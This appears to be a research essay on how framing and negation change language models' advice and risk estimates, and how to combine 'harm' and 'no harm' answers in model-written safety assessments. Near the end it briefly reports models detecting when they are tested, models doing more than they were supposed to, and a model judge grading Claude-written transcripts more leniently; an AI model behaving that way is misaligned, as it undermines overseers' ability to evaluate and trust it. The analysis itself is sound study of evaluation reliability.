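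Zhang and colleagues also had three people rate 140 pairs of responses without telling them which wording had produced each one. On a five-point scale, the raters thought that responses to the loss version made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). They saw no clear difference in how certain the responses sounded. The raters agreed only moderately, and if a response repeated the wording of its prompt, that wording may have influenced their ratings.

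### Randomness, rewording and the asker's mood

The researchers checked whether randomness could explain the changes by rewriting 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and running every prompt three times on three of the models. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%, so randomness explains only a small part of the changes.

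This doesn't show how much a rewording without a negative would change the advice. Zhang and colleagues' neutral prompts could help show that, because they also state the chance of success, but comparisons with them are secondary in the study. Still, general instability wouldn't explain why the changes went overwhelmingly towards "no".

The rates for individual models look less dependable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation 32.6% of the time in the full test but only 14.1% of the time on the conversational prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The smaller set of scenarios may explain some of these differences, but it would be unwise to choose a model by its place in the table.

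When rewording the odds changes the answer, it's also hard to say which answer is wrong. The prompts don't state how much the user could gain or lose, so "uncertain" is a reasonable answer at any of the four odds. And a user who mentions the chance that an investment won't pay off may be having doubts, which an adviser could fairly take into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that consistent advice can still be bad advice. But two users with the same odds and the same doubts could get different answers because they phrased the odds differently.

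### The "not" or the failure?

The loss version differs from the gain version in three ways. It contains a "not", it draws attention to the bad outcome, and it gives a different number. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show that negation caused the changes.

However, we can rule out that the models often overlooked the "not", because their risk ratings rose at every level, and rose most when the real chance of success was 20%. If they had often read an 80% chance of not succeeding as an 80% chance of success, their ratings would have fallen when the real chance of success was 20% and risen sharply when it was 80%.

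An experiment on people shows how to separate the effect of the word "not" from the effect of the outcome described. In *"Alive" or "Not Dead"*, Kreiner and Gamliel (2019) described the same exam results in four ways.

| | "Pass" | "Fail" |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | 65% passed | 65% didn't fail |
| **Bad outcome** | 35% didn't pass | 35% failed |

In three experiments, people's evaluations depended strongly on which outcome the sentence described, and less on whether it used the word "pass" or "fail". Zhang and colleagues' two versions both belong in the "Pass" column, since both mention a positive outcome and the loss version denies it. If models react as people do, attention to a bad outcome probably affects them more than the word "not" does.

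A test on models would also need the two negated wordings, "not failing" and "not passing". If "not" itself makes models more cautious, they should rate a 65% chance of not failing as worse than a 65% chance of passing, and a 35% chance of failing as better than a 35% chance of not passing. The test would need scenarios like exams, where not passing means failing. Treatments would be unsuitable, because one that doesn't lead to a positive outcome might do harm or might do nothing.

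### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose rewriting the odds before the model gives its advice, so that the prompt always states both the chance of a positive outcome and the chance of no positive outcome. They call this probability canonicalization. On the 32 conversational scenarios, it cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% and the average difference in risk ratings from 0.363 points to about zero.

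These results are less impressive than they look, because the method turns a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding into the same sentence. The gain and loss prompts are then identical, so only randomness can make the answers differ. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% disagreement between repeated runs of a single prompt. Any rewriting that gave both users the same sentence would have done about as well, including one that stated only the chance of success.

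The method could still be useful, because software that rewrites the odds would give both users the same prompt. But the experiment doesn't show that the advice improves or that the combined sentence is neutral. The sentence always gives the chance of success first, and a version that began with failure might produce more cautious advice.

For the other remedy, the researchers left the odds as the user had phrased them but told the model to work out the probabilities of both success and failure and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. The rate of changed recommendations fell by only about a third, from 34.2% to 22.8%, and the difference in risk ratings fell from 0.363 to 0.154.

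Studies of people offer some evidence that stating both sides reduces framing effects, but the results are mixed. Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, report that attribute framing has less effect when a message contains both the positive and the negative description. But in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did people who saw only survival rates, while those who saw only death rates were less inclined to choose it.

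### When loss wording favors the gamble

Loss aversion may lead a model to choose a riskier option to avoid a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with four scenarios modeled on the disease problem: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The loss versions described the safe option as a certain loss, such as 400 deaths, and all six models chose it less often than in the gain versions. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

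The direction of the effect depends on the decision. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, only the proposed action came with odds, and the loss wording made that action look worse. Here the safe option also involved a loss, which was guaranteed. A safety assessment that compares a guaranteed small harm with a chance of a larger one would resemble the second case.

More information usually narrowed the gap, but rarely made it small. Before choosing, the models could read up to two, three or four of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and side effects. The gap was smaller than without cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but clearly under 10 points in only two. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so the gap may have narrowed partly because models became more likely to choose the safe option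 under either wording.

Models' answers to familiar problems are a poor guide to how they behave on other problems. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in deaths, which closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's original. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no framing effect in GPT-OSS-120B until the prompt named the effect. The model then chose the sure option 99% of the time in the gain version and 38% in the loss version. The effect was even larger in invented scenarios, so the model wasn't simply recalling the published result. It may have been using what it had learned about the effect to imitate it.

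In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles. Describing the outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected conversational models but hardly affected models trained for mathematical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the second group, yet it changed its recommendation in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' sets.

Differences between the tasks probably explain this. The gambles gave exact payoffs and probabilities, so a model could calculate which was worth more. It can't do that for the startup, because the prompt doesn't say what the investment might return. The two studies also seem to use "loss" differently. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions. That criterion suits gambles in which winnings have become losses, but not two descriptions of the same outcome.

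### Good news and bad news in one sentence

Real evidence seldom comes as a pair of matching percentages. Customer reviews, for example, often mix praise with complaints. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements in Amazon reviews. They had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite tone to each statement. Five people and eleven models then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall.

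The models' judgments correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher. Adding good news to a bad review changed people's judgments more often than adding bad news to a good one, and the same was true of every model except GPT-4o.

WildFrame uses a broader meaning of framing than the other studies in this section, because the added clause contains new information. One example, "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way", describes a worse event than winning the prize alone, so a model can change its answer after reading the second half without contradicting itself. The dataset therefore shows how models weigh good and bad news together, but can't show whether they treat equivalent statements alike. In a separate check that comes closer to testing this, the researchers paraphrased the text without changing the facts, and the models kept their positive or negative label only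 a little over 70% of the time.

A safety assessment doesn't always need a model to agree with people. One reviewer wrote that aspartame, an artificial sweetener, caused memory loss and stomach trouble, and GPT-4 added that this had encouraged the reviewer to eat a healthier diet. Four of the five people judged the combined statement positive. When GPT-5-mini disagreed with a unanimous human verdict, it was often because people had judged a story of serious harm positive for its hopeful ending and the model had not. The model's answer would be more useful to a company searching its reviews for injuries.

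## What this means for risk assessments written by models

Models already estimate risks, grade other models' answers for danger and review safety reports before publication. Wording can affect all of this work, and its effect matters most when a risk is small and a decision depends on whether the estimate is above or below a cutoff. Asking for the probability of harm and the probability of no harm, several times each, shows how much an estimate depends on the question's wording, though not whether the estimate is right.

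### What models write and grade today

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models stood in for human experts and estimated the inputs to a calculation of the risk from AI-assisted ransomware attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes an example of such a prompt, in which the model must estimate the "most plausible success rate" of a certain kind of attacker at one step of an attack. The attacker's success harms the victim, so the model is estimating *h* rather than *s*. The prompt also includes a reminder that practical obstacles make failure "MORE likely", which could itself lower the estimate.

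Other models give ratings. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), models and cybersecurity professionals rated the risk in the same 18 scenarios. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tests a model that labels chatbots' responses to users who may be suicidal, with labels such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". *Safe for Whom?* (2025) includes a rubric for rating chatbots' advice on matters such as debt, with seven levels from "Negligible" to "Virtually Certain". All seven describe how likely harm is rather than how likely the user is to be fine.

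Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The company sets these ratings, but models do part of the work behind such reports. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors had used Anthropic's models for eleven months, in about 133 million exchanges, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. The reassurance therefore depends on the model's judgments about the transcripts it didn't flag.

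Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a short review written entirely by an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, of a draft of the card's alignment section. Anthropic asked whether the draft contained "any material misrepresentations" and whether it was "a fair summary". Mythos 5 called it "accurate and unusually candid", listed some omissions, and concluded that none amounted to a material misrepresentation. Anthropic in effect asked about both the fault and its absence, which is good practice. But it asked both questions in the same conversation, where a model can make its answers match.

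### From the question to the final sentence

Wording can affect an assessment at several stages. Suppose a model's underlying estimate of the cleaning product's risk is 7%. It has a rejection bias of 3 points, so it answers 4% when asked about injury and 90% when asked about no injury, which implies a risk of 10%. Suppose also that its underlying estimate rises by 2 points if the evidence summary counts the testers who reacted, and falls by 2 if it counts those who didn't. These numbers are invented, but Zhang and colleagues' models also rated risks higher when the prompt gave the chance of a bad result.

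| | Summary counts testers with no reaction | Summary counts testers who reacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked about injury** | 2% | 6% |
| **Asked about no injury** | 8% | 12% |

The two effects add up in the top left and bottom right cells, where the stated risk is 5 points too low and 5 points too high, respectively. They mostly cancel in the other two cells, which are each within a point of 7%. The company sends products with a stated risk above 5% to a toxicologist, so this product would skip that review only with the top left combination.

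Turning the number into a rating can then hide or enlarge a wording effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's latest system card, quotes a scale on which a model judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10. Anthropic then reports the share that scored 6 or higher. A wording that moved a score from 2 to 5 would leave this share unchanged, while one that moved it from 5 to 6 would raise it.

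If the model's final sentence describes its 2% as "very unlikely to cause injury", a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 7.5%, as the older studies suggest, will end up close to the original 7% by luck. The summary can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low".

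Long arguments often mix statements about harm with statements about preventing it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, lists the steps of Anthropic's argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts in ways a reasonable person would object to. Anthropic multiplies the probability that a problem exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. One step is that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and another is that certain kinds of harm are "likely to be mitigated".

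If a model estimated probabilities for steps like these, mixing the two kinds of wording could help. Suppose the correct answers are a 10% chance that a problem exists and an 80% chance that safeguards stop it, so the risk is 10% × 20% = 2%. An agreement bias that adds 5 points to each answer changes them to 15% and 85%. The two errors nearly cancel, and the risk becomes 15% × 15%, or about 2.3%. But if the second question had asked how likely the safeguards were to fail, the bias would have raised that answer from 20% to 25%. The risk would then be 15% × 25%, or about 3.8%, almost double the correct figure.

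### Why a small risk is the hard case

The model gave a 4% chance that the cleaning product would cause injury and a 90% chance that it would not. The second answer implies a 10% risk, so the two risk estimates fall on opposite sides of the company's cutoff. The table shows several ways to combine the answers into one figure, and applies each to this pair and to a pair with the same 6-point gap in the middle of the scale.

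| Method | 4% and 90% | 50% and 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the injury answer | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Use only the no-injury answer | 10.0% | 56.0% |
| Average the two risks | 7.0% | 53.0% |
| Average them in log-odds | 6.4% | 53.0% |
| Divide *h* by *h* + *s* | 4.3% | 53.2% |

In the middle of the scale, the three combining methods agree to within a quarter of a point, so the choice hardly matters. For the small risk, the company would send the product to the toxicologist under two of the methods but not under the third.

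Rounding also distorts small risks more. If a model favored "95%" as heavily as Qwen3-32B did and wrote it for every product it considered safe, it would put all of them exactly on the company's 5% cutoff. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used a format that makes this less likely. Kauk asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and told them to answer with a number between 0 and 1, using as many decimal places as they needed.

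### What each method assumes

Averaging the two risks is correct if the model shifts both answers by the same number of points. A rejection bias of 3 points would do this, so averaging would recover the 7%. But the assumption must fail for very small risks, because a model can't take 3 points off a risk of 1%.

Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 4% risk means odds of 1 to 24 and a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of 24 times 9, which gives odds of about 1 to 14.7, or a probability of 6.4%. This method is correct if the bias multiplies the odds of whichever claim the question states by the same factor, here about 0.61. Such a bias shrinks near 0% and 100% and never pushes an answer past them. Huang's formula for yes-or-no verdicts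 treats the effect of wording in the same way.

Dividing *h* by *h* + *s* rescales the answers to add up to 100%. This is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that both answers are too low by the same proportion, as they would be if the model had set aside 6% for "can't tell". The injury answer is small, so rescaling raises it by only about a quarter of a point, while the no-injury answer rises by almost 6 points. The estimated risk of injury is therefore almost the same as if the second question had not been asked. A company that always rescaled would approve this product because of the formula it chose.

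All three methods give the wrong figure if the model answered only one of the questions incorrectly. If it overlooked the "not" in one conversation out of fifteen, its injury answer of 4% was correct. If it instead misjudged the injury question and answered the no-injury question well, the correct figure for injury is 10%.

Repeating the questions gives some guidance on how to weight the answers. Suppose the injury answers typically vary by 1 percentage point and the no-injury answers by 4. If random variation were the only problem, the best estimate would weight each answer by one over the square of its variation. The injury answer would then count 16 times as much as the no-injury answer, and the estimate would be about 4.4%. But a steady answer can still be biased, so this calculation can't settle the matter either. When the methods put a product on different sides of the cutoff, the company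 should see both answers and send the product to the toxicologist.

### When both questions give the same risk

Suppose instead that the model answers 4% and 96%. These add up to 100%, which rules out some wording effects. But the model may still have misjudged the product in a way that affects both answers equally, since both depend on the same product sheet and the same training text about chemicals.

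Kauk's results show that agreement between models can be weak evidence that their estimates are right. The middle 90% of the 241 models, which came from 33 developers, put the risk from AI between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of estimates from AI researchers who had answered the same question ran from 0% to 70%. The models could agree because they are all right, but Kauk thinks their estimates plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters or other experts. Kauk also used a single English prompt that asked only about the harm, so we don't know whether the models would have answered 90% if asked for the chance of avoiding it.

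Only outcomes can show which estimate is accurate, and checking small risks requires many outcomes. If 100 buyers use the cleaning product, a 4% risk should injure about 4 of them and a 10% risk about 10. A company that chose between the two estimates by checking whether at least 7 buyers were injured would still choose wrongly about one time in nine. Estimates of catastrophic risks can't be checked this way because nobody can wait for the outcomes.

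### How to ask

For a risk that matters, the evidence so far supports the following procedure.

1. Define the outcome precisely enough that the two questions are exact opposites, and tell the model that the software always asks both.
2. Give the evidence in both forms, such as "4 of 100 testers reacted and 96 did not", and keep it identical in every prompt.
3. Choose a method for combining the answers before seeing them. Otherwise it's tempting to pick the one that gives the more convenient result.
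4. Ask about harm and about no harm in separate conversations. Add a rewording of the harm question that contains no negative, because the forecasting experiments found that any rewording can move an estimate.
5. Ask each question several times, to find out how much the answers vary by chance.
6. Report the size and direction of the gap along with the estimate.
7. In the final sentence, put the number next to the word.

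Averaging several answers from a model gives a more reliable estimate than asking it once. When Kauk asked each model once, only about 54% of the variation in the estimates came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was chance. Averaging five answers raised that share to 85%. These figures imply that one model's answers to the same question typically varied by roughly 4 points.

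If the cleaning product's answers varied that much, the company could learn almost nothing from a single pair of them. The chance variation in the gap would be about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), nearly as large as the gap itself. With five answers to each question, it would fall to about 2.5 points, so an average gap of −6 would probably be real. But the combined estimate of 7% would still be uncertain by 1.3 points, so it would be hard to be sure that the risk is above 5%. With 20 answers to each question, that uncertainty would fall to about 0.6 points.

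Answers about a real product may vary less than answers about the chance of human extinction, because a product sheet leaves much less room for guessing. When the prompt contained clean data about a stock, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 95% of the time. That's a reason to measure the variation for each type of question instead of using Kauk's figure.

Averaging more answers doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. If the model's answer to the injury question is always 3 percentage points too low, its average over a thousand conversations will be 3 points too low as well.

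### Why the number should stand beside the word

Many organizations try to standardize the meaning of probability words with an official scale. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compares the IPCC's scale with two that intelligence agencies used at the time. The table shows which phrase each scale assigns to the possible risks of the cleaning product.

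| Risk | IPCC | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Very unlikely | Remote | Remote or highly unlikely |
| 7% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Remote or highly unlikely |
| 10% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | No phrase |

The British scale has no phrase for 10% because "highly unlikely" ends just below that and "unlikely" starts at 15%. On all three scales, the gap between the model's two answers is large enough to change the wording of the final sentence.

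Readers may not follow a published scale. Ho and colleagues analyzed how people in Britain and Australia interpreted sentences from an IPCC report when they could consult the IPCC's scale as they read. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official ranges. The IPCC reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but most people use it more loosely.

Ho and colleagues built new scales from the numbers a group of Americans gave for each phrase. On these, "very unlikely" covers 0–15% and "very likely" starts at 65% or 75%. Between 40% and 50% of the British and Australian estimates fell within the new ranges, which is a clear improvement but still leaves at least half outside them. Part of the improvement may come from the new ranges covering the whole scale, while the IPCC's four phrases leave out everything from 33% to 66%. On the new scales,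 the cleaning product would be "very unlikely" to injure anyone at either 4% or 10%, so a reader couldn't tell which estimate the model had made.

Putting the number in the sentence works better. Researchers tested this with the same kind of forecast that Mandel and Kelly used, in which 1,000 civilians were threatened. They showed people NATO's scale and then asked what probability an analyst had in mind. Readers who saw only "likely" or "unlikely" typically answered about 50% for both words. Readers who saw the range printed beside the word, such as "likely (60%–90%)", followed the scale much more closely. They did no better than readers who saw the range with no word, so the improvement came from the range.

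For the cleaning product, the final sentence could read as follows, which is clumsy but tells the toxicologist what the company knows: "We estimate that 7 in 100 buyers will need medical treatment within 30 days (very unlikely), but the estimate was 4 in 100 when we asked about injury and 10 in 100 when we asked about no injury."

### Are wording effects worth worrying about?

A developer could fairly object that wording is a smaller problem than factual errors, which may do far more damage than a gap of a few percentage points between wordings. Strong models can also be very coherent when the question is precise, as GPT-OSS-120B was with stock returns.

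Two papers found problems in models' risk estimates that would not show up even if the models' answers to positive and negative questions matched perfectly. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, the models' ratings broadly followed the same pattern as those of senior and specialist professionals across 18 scenarios, but were consistently lower on average. The models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also tended to give lower estimates than human experts. On some inputs, they estimated that attackers would gain less from an AI that could do a harder task than from one limited to an easier task, which makes little sense.

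Model judges make such mistakes too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the judge disagreed with a clinician about whether a response had high potential for harm in 114 of 1,350 comparisons (8.4%). In 61 of these, the judge missed a response that the clinician had rated that way, and in the other 53, it gave that rating when the clinician had not. The best judges in Hwang and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves on about 6% of texts when asked opposite questions, so the two kinds of error may be similarly common, although the tasks were very different. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

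The largest errors in a risk assessment may come from missing evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents in which its models did more than they were supposed to. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from an earlier model and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought the tests behind that rating might have missed some bad behavior, partly because the model could detect when it was being tested.

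Human judgment also affects the final rating. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" as a precaution, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying what result would have led to a different rating. If a rating has no fixed cutoff, it's hard to say how a 3-point shift from wording would affect it.

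The objection is weaker for decisions that have a cutoff. Under the company's 5% rule, a small gap can change the outcome for the product, even if the model's chemistry is accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was also less coherent when its prompt contained other material besides clean data, as a product file would. Checking for a wording effect takes a few extra queries, while checking the facts requires experts or years of data.

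How much effort the company puts into checking for a wording effect can depend on the first pair of answers. If the model gives 0.1% for injury and 99.8% for no injury, the implied risks of injury are 0.1% and 0.2%. The second is double the first, but both are so far below 5% that the company would do better to spend its time checking the product sheet. If the model gives 4% and 90%, the implied risks are 4% and 10%, and more conversations can show whether the gap is more than random variation. The company will have to test the product on more people to find out which answer is closer to the truth.
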